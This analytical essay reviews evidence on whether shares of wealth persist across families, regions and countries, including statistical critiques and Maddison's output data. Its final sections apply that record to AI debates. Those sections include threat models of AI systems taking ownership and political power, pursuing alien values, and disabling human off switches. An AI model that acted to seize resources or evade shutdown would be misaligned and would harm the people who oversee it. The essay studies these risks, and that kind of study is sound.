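Survivorship bias also affects estimates of persistence among peoples. The estimates trace the ancestors of people alive today, so a people that conquest and disease nearly wiped out has very little weight in them. Acemoglu and colleagues note that much of the native population of North America and New Zealand did not survive colonialism. Those peoples lost almost their entire share of the wealth of their homelands, and an average over today's population barely reflects that loss.

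Putterman and Weil also found more inequality today within countries whose people come from places with very different early histories. Groups from places with long histories of farming and organised states tend to be richer. Some of these groups may have competed better, but others, such as the Spanish in Peru, began by seizing land and labour.

### Regions, roads and bombed cities

Places seem to have kept their positions within countries better than Acemoglu and colleagues' comparison between countries suggests. William Maloney and Felipe Valencia Caicedo's study of the Americas, summarised in *The population centres that Columbus found in 1492 persist as major cities* (LSE Business Review, 2017), found that areas with dense populations before colonisation tend to be more populous and prosperous today than other parts of the same country. One reason is that colonists settled near the people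 whose labour and trade they wanted. This persistence does not prove that the sites are still good ones, because firms and workers may cluster in a city for reasons that are centuries out of date, as the two researchers point out in another LSE post (2017).

Chanda and Ruan (2017), in *Early Urbanization and the Persistence of Regional Disparities within Countries*, extended the comparison to as many as 2,054 regions in 135 countries. They found that urban development in 1850 is strongly associated with economic development today, so regional rankings have often persisted through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers.

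Wartime destruction provides a sharper test because researchers can compare the same cities before and after a known shock. American bombers destroyed much of 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War. Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that the typical bombed city regained its former size relative to other Japanese cities within about 15 years. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki eventually returned to their earlier growth paths.

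This is one of the few findings in this literature about an actual share, each city's share of population. It shows how strongly harbours, transport links and surviving neighbours draw people back. The families who had owned the shops and factories may not have recovered their wealth, since newcomers can rebuild a city just as well.

An old advantage may last only while people keep using it. Carl-Johan Dalgaard and his co-authors compared areas across the former Roman Empire and found that places with more Roman roads have more roads and more economic activity today. In the Middle East and North Africa, where camels replaced wheeled vehicles for more than a thousand years, the link is too weak to detect. If the Romans had built roads to places that would have prospered anyway, the link should have survived there too.

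### When random noise predicts the present

Most persistence studies treat each place as separate evidence, but neighbouring places resemble one another. Belgium and the Netherlands have similar climates, trading partners and histories, so a researcher with data on one learns little by adding the other. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) shows how badly treating such places as separate evidence can mislead researchers.

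1. They scatter 250 imaginary towns over a square.
2. They give each town a random "historical" value, but make neighbouring towns' values similar.
3. They generate a "modern" value for each town in the same way, without any reference to the first.
4. They test whether the historical values predict the modern ones.

Because there is no real link, a sound test should give a significant result in about 5 per cent of trials. The usual test gave one in 38 per cent. In 8 per cent of trials, the calculated probability of so strong a link arising by chance was below one in ten thousand. For estimating an average, the 250 towns provide about as much information as 12 independent ones.

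Large-scale geographic patterns create a similar problem. Northern Italy differs from southern Italy in many ways, so almost any historical variable with a north–south pattern will seem to predict modern incomes there.

In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly examined 27 published studies. He replaced each study's main historical variable with random noise that had a similar geographical pattern, and in most cases the noise predicted the modern outcome at least as well. In *Understanding Persistence*, his follow-up on 25 studies, the estimated effects typically fell by more than half once he allowed for broad geographical trends.

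### The re-estimates

Conley and Kelly (2025) re-estimated the main result of each of 30 well-known studies. They removed broad geographical patterns and tested significance using a few large blocks of places, usually four, instead of treating every place as independent. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5 per cent level.

The table shows the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the reported one if no link exists. Researchers usually want this below 0.05.

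| Result | Original method | Allowing for simple geographical trends | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbanisation in 1500 and income in former colonies | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Technology in 1000 BC and income | 0.002 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Genetic distance from the United States and income | Below 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Activity of the Spanish Inquisition and local income | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.03 |
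| Punishment of tricksters in folklore and trust | 0.004 | Below 0.001 | 0.03 |

The first row is the reversal of fortune, and the third comes from an earlier study by Spolaore and Wacziarg. The final figure for the reversal also leaves out Hong Kong, an outlier. Two results passed the first test, one on the Inquisition in Spanish towns and one on folk tales, but the Inquisition result failed a second, more cautious test.

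These corrections undermine the general rule that early prosperity made colonies poor, but they do not show that the other effects are absent. A test based on four blocks can detect only a very strong or very consistent effect, and Conley and Kelly conclude that whether history matters enormously or hardly at all cannot be determined from the available data. The contrast between Canada and Peru, for example, also remains a historical fact whatever the statistical tests show.

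Comin and colleagues had already found that technology in 1000 BC was not a robust predictor of modern income, so that failure does little to weaken their argument. Conley and Kelly did not test Comin and colleagues' main result, which is for technology in 1500, or any result adjusted for ancestry. The ancestry results still have a related problem. Canada and New Zealand are far apart, but emigrants from the same part of Europe settled both, so they are not independent tests of whether a people's early lead lasts.

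Comin and colleagues have one piece of evidence that does not depend on comparing whole countries. They compared sectors within each country and found that if a country's transport, for example, was advanced relative to its general level of technology, it tended to remain so. A country's climate or quality of government cannot easily explain this, because those affect every sector. But the finding supports the persistence of particular technologies more than the persistence of national wealth.

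Some leading persistence researchers have taken up the criticism, including Sascha Becker, who had linked Protestantism to literacy in nineteenth-century Germany, and Hans-Joachim Voth, who had co-written the Inquisition study. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) provides software that checks whether differences between places build up with distance in a way that creates false correlations, and corrects for it. Future studies can run these checks routinely, but the software does not increase the number of independent countries available to compare.

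### From relative income to shares

Even a correct correlation between past and present incomes would provide little information about shares. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and one is 1.5 times as rich per person as the other in 1500 and ten times as rich today. The richer country has kept its rank, but its share of their combined output has risen from 60 to 91 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues' estimates suggest that income gaps between countries are much larger now than in 1500. If the descendants of early technological leaders stayed ahead, their share of output probably rose during industrialisation.

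*Another, Simpler Look* compares eight to eleven world regions at sixteen dates over up to ten thousand years, using city sizes, economic complexity and income. The regions' ranking was fairly stable only for limited periods. Early advantages lasted for a while but not indefinitely, which fits how Western Europe, China and the Middle East have changed places.

A country's share of world output also depends on its population. If its income per person stays at four times the world average while its share of the world's population falls from 5 to 2 per cent, its share of world output falls from 20 to 8 per cent, but a persistence study would record no change.

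## Countries' shares of world output through industrialisation and catch-up

After 1700, population and income per person both grew faster than ever before, but growth accelerated at different times in different places, so countries' shares of world output changed greatly. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated those shares in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, valuing every country's output at the same prices. The table gives his figures, in per cent, and a column of recent figures calculated on a different basis.

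| | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 2001 | 2026, at market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Western Europe, including the UK | 21.9 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 26.2 | 20.3 | – |
| United States | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 27.3 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| China | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 16.8 |
| India (with Pakistan and Bangladesh until 1913) | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 3.2 |

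The last column comes from International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts, as reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) and, for Britain and India, in 凤凰网's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026). Market exchange rates make poorer countries' economies look smaller because prices there are lower. Adjusted for these price differences, China's share of world output was 19.6 per cent in 2025, according to Statistics Times' *Countries by projected GDP* (2025).

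Maddison warned that his figures for years before 1820 involve more conjecture than his later ones. Newer estimates quoted by Crafts (2014) in *Industrialization* put Chinese income per person in 1700 about 40 per cent above Maddison's figure, which would raise China's share of world output that year from 22 to 29 per cent. In *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, Bolt and van Zanden (2024) tested other sets of prices and kept Maddison's 1990 prices as the main basis for the older figures, but adjusted the comparison between Britain and the United States.

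Industry moved faster than total output, which includes farming and services. Crafts reproduces Paul Bairoch's estimates of each region's share of world industrial production, in per cent:

| Year | Britain | Rest of Western Europe | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 15.2 | 0.1 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
| 1830 | 9.5 | 18.1 | 2.5 | 29.8 | 17.6 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 25.4 | 7.2 | 19.5 | 8.6 |
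| 1880 | 22.9 | 30.0 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 2.7 |
| 1913 | 13.6 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Britain's share of world industrial output fell by two fifths between 1880 and 1913, although its economy was growing by nearly 2 per cent a year. India's total output grew by more than four fifths between 1820 and 1913, but its share of world output fell by more than half. In China, output itself fell by about a sixth between 1820 and 1870.

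Countries' shares of world output still changed more slowly than family fortunes. Britain's share fell by about 0.8 per cent a year from 1870 to 2001, whereas the Rockefellers' listed share of American wealth fell by nearly 5 per cent a year.

### Whether Britain's share rose eightfold

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) states that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The figure is correct for 1500 to 1900, the dates given in a footnote, but not for the industrial revolution alone. On Maddison's figures, the share had already grown about two and a half times by 1700, well before industrialisation. It roughly tripled from 1700 to its peak in 1870, and rose by about 70 per cent from 1820 to 1870.

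The table uses Maddison's data to express several changes in output share as the change in population share multiplied by the change in income per person relative to the world average.

| Country and period | Share of output | Share of population | Relative income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1500–1870 | × 7.9 | × 2.7 | × 2.9 |
| Britain, 1700–1870 | × 3.1 | × 1.7 | × 1.8 |
| Britain, 1870–2001 | × 0.36 | × 0.39 | × 0.91 |
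| United States, 1820–1913 | × 10.5 | × 5.7 | × 1.8 |
| Japan, 1950–73 | × 2.6 | × 0.84 | × 3.1 |
| China, 1973–2001 | × 2.7 | × 0.92 | × 2.9 |

The rise in Britain's share of world output owed about as much to population as to income, but its decline after 1870 was almost entirely due to population. British income per person was 3.6 times the world average in 1870 and 3.3 times in 2001, while Britain's share of the world's people fell from 2.5 to 1 per cent, partly because most of Ireland became independent. Population also explains most of the rise in the American share, and many of the new Americans were emigrants from Europe.

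Maddison counts India and the other colonies separately, so Britain's figure excludes their output. In 1870 Britain produced 9 per cent of world output, but the British government also ruled India, which brought the total to 21 per cent. Output figures also leave out the income British investors earned from property abroad, so their share of world wealth may have held up better than Britain's share of world output.

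Britain's rise in income depended heavily on trade, according to a model of the British economy built by Gregory Clark, Kevin O'Rourke and Alan Taylor, whose summary the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Britain Was Too Small*. Without the Americas, British growth would have been much the same, because Britain could have bought its cotton, sugar and timber elsewhere. But if a victorious France had cut Britain off from most foreign markets, British incomes would have risen by 5 per cent between the 1760s and the 1850s instead of 45 per cent. The three conclude that the scale of the industrial revolution depended on military power as well as on machines.

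### How copying limited the lead

Suppose a country produces 5 per cent of world output and grows by 2 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 1 per cent, which are roughly the British and world growth rates of 1820–70. After a century, its output has grown about 2.7-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and its share is 12.4 per cent. If the other countries learn its methods after 30 years and then match its growth, its share stops rising at 6.6 per cent. To bring that share back down, they have to grow faster than the leader for a time.

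Britain tried to slow the copying. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2026), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, used British patents from 1700 to 1849 and French ones from 1791 to 1844 to estimate how much France learned anyway. They distinguish two ways in which an invention can cross a border:

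- French inventors may build on a British idea to invent something new. Rosenberger and colleagues found little of this.
- French producers may simply use the British invention. This happened on a considerable scale.

They then simulated two economies that began with the same technology. One had Britain's conditions for inventors, which made technical knowledge easier to get, and the other had France's. In isolation, the British economy grew about 1 percentage point a year faster for two decades, and was still growing 0.3 points faster after four. When the economies could share inventions, the British one grew only about half a point faster at first and 0.1 points faster after three decades. After forty years, its lead was roughly 15 per cent with sharing, compared with nearly 40 per cent without it.

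These results depend on the model's structure, and many inventions were never patented, though Rosenberger and colleagues found similar patterns among unpatented inventions shown at the Great Exhibition of 1851. The model also considers only one British advantage. Britain's actual lead in industrial growth in the early nineteenth century was between 0.6 and 1.2 percentage points a year, so other causes, such as the disruption of the French Revolution, must have contributed.

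Hanson reads Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor's results as showing that Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained on everyone else. Maddison's figures do not support this for the first century of industrialisation. Britain's share of Western European output rose from 13 per cent in 1700 to 27 per cent in 1870, while the rest of Western Europe's share of world output rose only from 19 to 24 per cent. Hanson's description fits the longer run much better. By 2001 Britain's share of Western European output had fallen back to 16 per cent, and the average Briton was only about 5 per cent richer than the average Western European.

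The United States overtook Britain without having to catch up in manufacturing. American industrial workers already produced 50 per cent more than British ones in 1870, according to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*. America was still poorer overall because so many of its people farmed. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, argues that the United States and Germany overtook Britain mainly because services improved and people left agriculture. He also thinks barriers to competition made Britain slower to respond to new technology after 1870.

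### Machines that were known but not used

A technology can reach a country long before most people there use it. Crafts finds that even in Britain, where James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, steam added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830 and had its largest effect between 1850 and 1870. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth buying in most places.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) studied when new technologies reached many countries and how intensively people there used them. Over two centuries, the delay before a new technology reached poor countries shrank relative to the delay in rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use grew. For instance, a country may get its first telephones only ten years after the United States and still have a twentieth as many per person half a century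 later. Comin and Mestieri attribute much of the divergence in incomes to late arrival in the nineteenth century and to limited use in the twentieth.

Copying a new machine did not always pay. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that in the 1770s a spinning jenny, a machine that spun many threads at once, earned 38 per cent a year on its price in England but only 2.5 per cent in France. In India its buyer would have lost money. The difference arose because the jenny saved labour, which was cheap in France and cheaper still in India. Nicholas Crafts objects that the machine cost much more in France, and that at the English price it would have earned a French buyer 24 per cent.

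Early success could also help a region keep its lead. Lancashire had about 46 per cent of the world's cotton spindles in both 1850 and 1903, even though by 1903 anyone could learn the technology and Lancashire's wages were six times Japan's and nine times China's. Crafts attributes this to the local concentration of suppliers, skilled workers and marketing expertise, which was harder for rivals to reproduce than the spindles were to buy.

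Politics kept other countries from following. Bombay had steam-powered cotton mills from the 1850s, so Indian industrialists knew about the machines. But India's colonial government would not shelter them from British competition. When it taxed imported cotton cloth at 3.5 per cent in 1896, it imposed the same tax on cloth from Indian mills. France had much stronger protection during the Napoleonic Wars, when the blockade kept British goods out and allowed some French industries to modernise.

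Limits on tariffs alone cannot explain why India failed to keep up, since treaties with the Western powers also limited Japan's tariffs until 1911. But Japan had its own government, which could set up model factories and technical schools. To the extent that colonial rule held India back, India's share fell because others prevented it from copying successful strategies, which counts against the strategy-stealing assumption.

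### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan's economy grew by 9.3 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, while the world economy grew by 4.9 per cent. Its income per person rose from slightly below the world average to 2.8 times the average, and its share of world output rose from 3.0 to 7.8 per cent. Japan's growth then slowed to about the world rate or less, as one would expect once a country has few foreign methods left to adopt. By 2026 its share was 3.4 per cent at market exchange rates, though a weak yen exaggerates the fall.

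South Korea's income per person had roughly caught up with Japan's by 2022, according to a chart from Forethought. This had little effect on countries' shares of world output, because South Korea has only about 0.6 per cent of the world's people. Even at three times the world's average income, it would produce less than 2 per cent of world output.

China's share of world output has recovered by far the most. Adjusted for price differences between countries, it has more than quadrupled since 1950, but at 19.6 per cent it is still well below the 32.9 per cent that Maddison estimated for 1820. The gap is again due to population. China's average income has risen from about nine tenths of the world average in 1820 to somewhat more than the average today, but its share of the world's people has fallen from 37 to about 17 per cent.

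### The dispute over general convergence

Poor countries fell behind for most of the industrial era, so three famous recoveries do not establish that they usually catch up. In *GDP per capita since 1820*, Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014) estimate that the richest countries were about five times as rich as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as rich in 1950.

Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You argued in 2022 that this had changed, and that poorer countries had on average grown faster than richer ones since about 2000. They suggested that better education and policies had made poorer countries more like rich ones. Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian had also found that poorer countries were catching up, starting in the mid-1990s.

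*The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) challenges the method behind the 2022 result, that of comparing countries' growth rates with their initial incomes. If two countries with incomes of 10 and 20 swap places, the method indicates strong convergence because the poorer country's income has doubled and the richer one's has halved, but the gap is as wide as before. To show that the gap has narrowed, researchers have to measure the spread of incomes directly.

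Another objection is that the poorest countries may not have been catching up. *(In)stability in the Dynamics of the Cross-Country Distribution of Income Per Capita* (2025) divides countries into low-, middle- and high-income groups and attributes the recent convergence to changes among high-income and, to a lesser extent, middle-income countries. Low-income countries made no progress relative to the average between 1970 and 2019, though the small size of the groups leaves some doubt.

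These studies usually count every country equally, so China has no more weight than Uruguay. World shares depend mainly on a few very large countries, so these shares can change enormously even if the typical poor country never catches up. In October 2026 the IMF reported that 32 countries accounted for 95 per cent of global growth, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). This is partly a matter of size, because large economies would produce most of the world's growth even if every country grew at the same rate. But the IMF also warned that the AI boom and high energy costs were widening the gaps between countries.

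## How the record has been used in arguments about AI

In work published by Forethought, Tom Davidson claims that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, and uses this to argue that AI could let one country outgrow the rest of the world. Once AI can do nearly all work, a country can turn its output into more workers, so he expects larger economies to grow faster than smaller ones. A country with more than half of world output could then outgrow all the others combined. The United States has about a quarter, and Davidson suggests that a rise like Britain's would take it to about 70 per cent. But Britain's rise took about four centuries. If American output grew as much relative to everyone else's as Britain's did from 1700 to 1870, the United States would only just pass half. Growth like Britain's from 1820 to 1870 would take it to about 38 per cent. AI workers would have to take the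 place of the population growth behind much of Britain's rise. The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which Britain could not do. Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to his argument, and thinks a leader could outgrow the world only through a concerted effort to prevent it.

The other well-known arguments are about owners of wealth, and they involve two different shares: a person's or family's share of what humans own, and humanity's share of all wealth, if AI systems can own or control property too. Suppose a family always has 1 per cent of human wealth, while AI systems go from owning nothing to owning half of everything. The family's share of all wealth falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. All historical records concern shares among humans, so they bear on humanity's share only by analogy.

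### Owning the next generation of workers

In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano argues that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the world today, and that AI may change this. His explanation for the weak effect is that nobody can own the next generation of people. If machines did the work instead of people, the world might come much closer to his naive model, in which shares stay constant. The table gives his four reasons why someone with 1 per cent of the world's capital loses influence today, and how machines could reverse each one.

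| Today | If machines do the work |
|---|---|
| The next generation does not reliably share the holder's values | Owners can choose the values of new machines |
| Most income is wages, so 1 per cent of capital earns only about 0.3 per cent of world output | The holder also owns about 1 per cent of the machine workers, and earns 1 per cent of output |
| Governments tax the holder and redistribute the money | Machines may win political representation, and 1 per cent of them share the holder's values |
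| The holder dies, and managers with other values take over | A machine with the holder's values can manage the fortune indefinitely |

Christiano also considers gains that go to lucky strangers. He argues that if the strangers are machines, someone who owns 1 per cent of everything will own 1 per cent of them too. This would remove one cause of displacement, because investors could own the machines that start future companies.

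Christiano's premise holds for families, whose leads mostly disappear over several centuries. It is less secure for larger groups, because the technology that people's ancestors had in 1500 is still associated with large differences in income between countries. However, statisticians dispute how reliable such links are.

His explanation is harder to confirm, because taxes may have mattered more than the difficulty of controlling heirs and workers. Taxes could account for most of the British aristocracy's losses. This makes the third row of the table very important, though it is also the most speculative. If only humans can vote, owning loyal machines does not protect anyone from taxation, and voters who have lost their wages will have more reason to tax the owners. Shares would freeze only if governments were unwilling or unable to redistribute wealth.

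Even then, shares would freeze only after machines took over the work. Christiano warns that influence could shift considerably during that transition, perhaps to machines with alien values. Someone with 1 per cent of the world's wealth today could lose most of it before shares froze. The histories of railways, cars and computers, in which new founders took much of the gain, are more relevant to this transition than to the stable period that might follow.

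### Value drift

A holder can also lose influence without losing money, if whoever inherits the money wants something else. *The strategy-stealing assumption* calls this the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing has failed historically. In Christiano's example, a sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future has no clear way to act on them, while one who wants later generations to get what they want has a much easier task.

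This claim is hard to test with financial records, because they show the size of fortunes but rarely what people wanted to do with them. Institutions that kept their money but changed their purpose, such as the Ford Foundation, provide some support. Some spending by heirs is also value drift, since a founder who wanted the fortune to grow has lost influence to heirs who wanted to spend it. But owners also lost fortunes to taxes, confiscation and poor investments, so it is unproven that drift mattered most.

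Christiano does not worry much about this kind of drift. He reasons that our own values exist because earlier generations gave way to later ones, so he is inclined to give way to the next. In 2019 he also thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within sixty years, which would make handing over to a new generation optional.

An AI system that can copy itself exactly never has to pass its resources to a successor with different goals. Humans could do the same only by living much longer or by entrusting their wealth to machines that keep following their wishes. If they did neither, an AI with a small share of the world's resources would have a strategy that humans could not copy, which would violate the strategy-stealing assumption.

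### The landed aristocracy as a precedent

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) disputes the view that humans will remain in charge of an AI economy because they will own the capital and live on the income from it. Millidge's precedent is the landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, just as factories and railways needed enormous investment. Within one or two centuries it was at best a minor force. The analogy puts all of humanity in the position of the aristocrats and AI systems in that of the industrialists.

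Millidge gives five mechanisms:

1. The form of capital changed. Factories could earn more than land and grow much larger, and owning the old kind of capital did not guarantee a move into the new kind.
2. Owners could not invest in everything. Most growth came from new firms, many of which needed little outside money. An industrialist could borrow enough for one mill and build an empire by reinvesting the profits.
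3. Some of the value leaked to others. A landlord knew roughly what a farm would yield and could charge the tenant almost all of the surplus. He did not know what a factory on the same site would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain.
4. Growth diluted the original owners, because newcomers took part of each round of new wealth. Faster growth shortens the rounds.
5. Owners had little control over managers, who knew much more about the business. Millidge expects this problem to be worse when the managers are AI systems that think faster than their shareholders.

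He does not expect the owners to become poor. Humans could live far better than they do today even as their share of the economy fell towards zero, just as a minor landowner's descendant now has better medicine than a duke once had.

The fourth mechanism depends heavily on the size of the leak, meaning the share of new wealth that goes to newcomers. Millidge uses 1 per cent as an illustration. At that rate, if existing owners divided the rest in proportion to their holdings, the economy would have to double about a hundred times before the original owners' share halved. If newcomers received half, two doublings would be enough, which would take about 47 years at 3 per cent annual growth and about five years at 30 per cent. Millidge thinks that existing owners probably get less than half of new value today. But today's newcomers are people, who can keep what they earn. AI systems could receive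 anything from none of the new wealth to almost all of it, depending on whether they can own property and whose goals they pursue.

### When the aristocrats lost, and to whom

The British record supports Millidge's premise about the outcome but does not clearly support it about the cause. Peers' recorded estates, which leave out most land, held up until the twentieth century, and taxes caused much of the later decline. It is unknown how much of their share landowners had already lost to industrialists.

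*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence without any sudden takeover, cites Millidge for the claim that English aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. This is a weak example because the aristocrats lost much of their power later, to voters and the tax authorities. In a close AI equivalent, AI systems would gain political power as well as run better companies.

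Some readers of Millidge's essay replied that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. This is true of British peers, but it does not contradict him, because a family can stay rich while losing most of its share of total wealth. British peers are also a biased sample, since people who think of surviving dukes tend to forget the French monarchy and the Qing dynasty, which fell to revolutions.

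Another reply challenges the analogy itself. If aristocrats had owned 60 per cent of the capital in 1780, and 60 per cent of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them, the aristocrats would have owned most of the new mills. They would not have had to guess what a factory could earn, because its builder would have told them, and its managers would not have used their knowledge against them. Humans would be in the same position if they could build fully loyal AI systems that were as productive as any others.

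No historical owner had such servants, so the record cannot show whether this would work. Christiano and Millidge seem to disagree more about whether owners will control their machines than about history. Even perfect loyalty would protect only humanity's total share, and the owners of a few successful AI companies could still gain at the expense of everyone else.

### Piketty's theory without workers

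In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask how humans would divide their wealth if they kept it. They accept the usual objection to Piketty's account of the past, that accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages as long as machines need workers. They compare capital owners to the owners of wells in a desert. Each new well is worth digging for its owner, but when water becomes abundant, its price falls so far that the owners earn less in total.

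Trammell and Patel argue that this correction disappears if robots can do all the work. Additional robots would stay useful no matter how many there were, and almost all income would go to the people who own them. Three things that have helped newcomers and poorer countries would also weaken.

- Founders of new companies now take a large part of the gains from new technology, which keeps old investors from capturing everything. If the entrepreneurs are AI systems, people who are already rich can own them and leave them to their heirs.
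- Young people now build up wealth by saving from their wages. Without valuable labour, they would depend on gifts and inheritances.
- Poor countries catch up by combining foreign technology with underused workers. If workers no longer matter, countries' relative incomes would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with. Natural resources would help some countries, but only about 5 per cent of world income currently goes to their owners.

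Income would at first become about as unequal as the ownership of productive capital. In the United States, the Gini index is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits and, Trammell and Patel estimate, well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of household-held shares, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. As an illustration, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini index for income might settle at 0.95 if everyone then saved and invested alike. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

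But people would save at different rates, and high returns would make the resulting gaps in wealth grow faster. Suppose one owner reinvests 90 per cent of the income from a fortune and another reinvests 80 per cent. If capital returns 5 per cent a year, the first owner's fortune takes about 145 years to double relative to the second's. If capital returns 100 per cent a year, it takes about 13 years.

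Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to end up belonging to people who are very rich at the start, save the most and take close to the amount of risk that the Kelly criterion recommends. These people would also need to stop themselves and their heirs from spending the money. Without wages, a family that spent its fortune could never rebuild it.

### How far the past supports this

The premise that capital accumulation used to correct itself is fairly well supported. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Rich lists also support the idea that founders disrupt old fortunes.

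The large fall in top shares after 1914, however, had more to do with war, inflation and taxes than with founders. AI would not automatically prevent any of these. Trammell and Patel concede this for taxes, and argue that a global progressive tax on capital would be almost the only way to limit inequality. They worry that capital would escape national taxes more easily than before. If returns are 5 per cent, an investor who has equal holdings in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes needs around a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. If returns are 100 per cent, it takes no more than a year.

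Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is more optimistic about taxation. His post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* replies to a similar essay, which predicted that wealth inequality would stay fixed for ever. He thinks governments will quite likely tax the rich enough to equalise wealth over time, because voters may be less tolerant of immortal billionaires who do nothing. Dividing estates among heirs would help less, since some owners would have few children or none. He adds that if people stop dying, the widest gap could be between those who began investing early and everyone born centuries later.

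Economists also doubt that labour would become worthless. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 per cent. Labour's share would fall to zero only if machines replaced people perfectly in every task, or if capital kept growing for ever because its return never fell below what savers require. A shortage of land or energy could stop that growth.

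Rapid progress could also have this effect, because it makes machines obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30 per cent of their value each year. If savers require a 5 per cent return, such a chip has to earn about 35 per cent a year before anyone will buy it. Albrecht thinks that capital's share of income might rise from its historical range of 30–40 per cent and settle at, say, 70 per cent. Workers could then still save and start companies, so turnover among the rich would slow but not stop.

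### Whether human owners would keep their property

In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but finds several unstated assumptions absurd. The conclusion requires humans to remain the main owners of capital, to make sensible decisions among AI systems that outthink them, and to have their property rights respected without limit, even over whole galaxies. If AI systems could own property, he argues, they would end up with all the capital because they would invest it best. If they could not, they would struggle to trade, and an economy that depended on them would work badly. On this view, it is a mistake to focus on how humans divide wealth among themselves.

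Mowshowitz adds that groups with a lot of wealth but little power have often had their wealth taken. The histories of church land and waqfs support this claim, although governments have seldom expropriated investors in general. Humans who lived on dividends while machines did the work and the fighting would, much like the monasteries, be rich but unable to defend themselves.

There are also precedents for supporting people who do not work. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that almost every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour it does not value highly, including the elderly and the disabled. They see no reason in principle why such transfers could not continue indefinitely. These precedents are weaker than they look because pensioners can vote and most taxpayers expect to be old one day.

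Trammell and Ho also describe the opposing view, that democracy spread after industrialisation partly because elites needed skilled workers and literate people in cities could organise strikes. Voting rights and welfare payments may not last if machines remove that bargaining power. One remedy they discuss is to give each citizen a piece of valuable equipment with an off switch, so that people could withdraw their capital as workers once withdrew their labour. The switch would work only if the machines, and whoever else controlled them, could not disable it.
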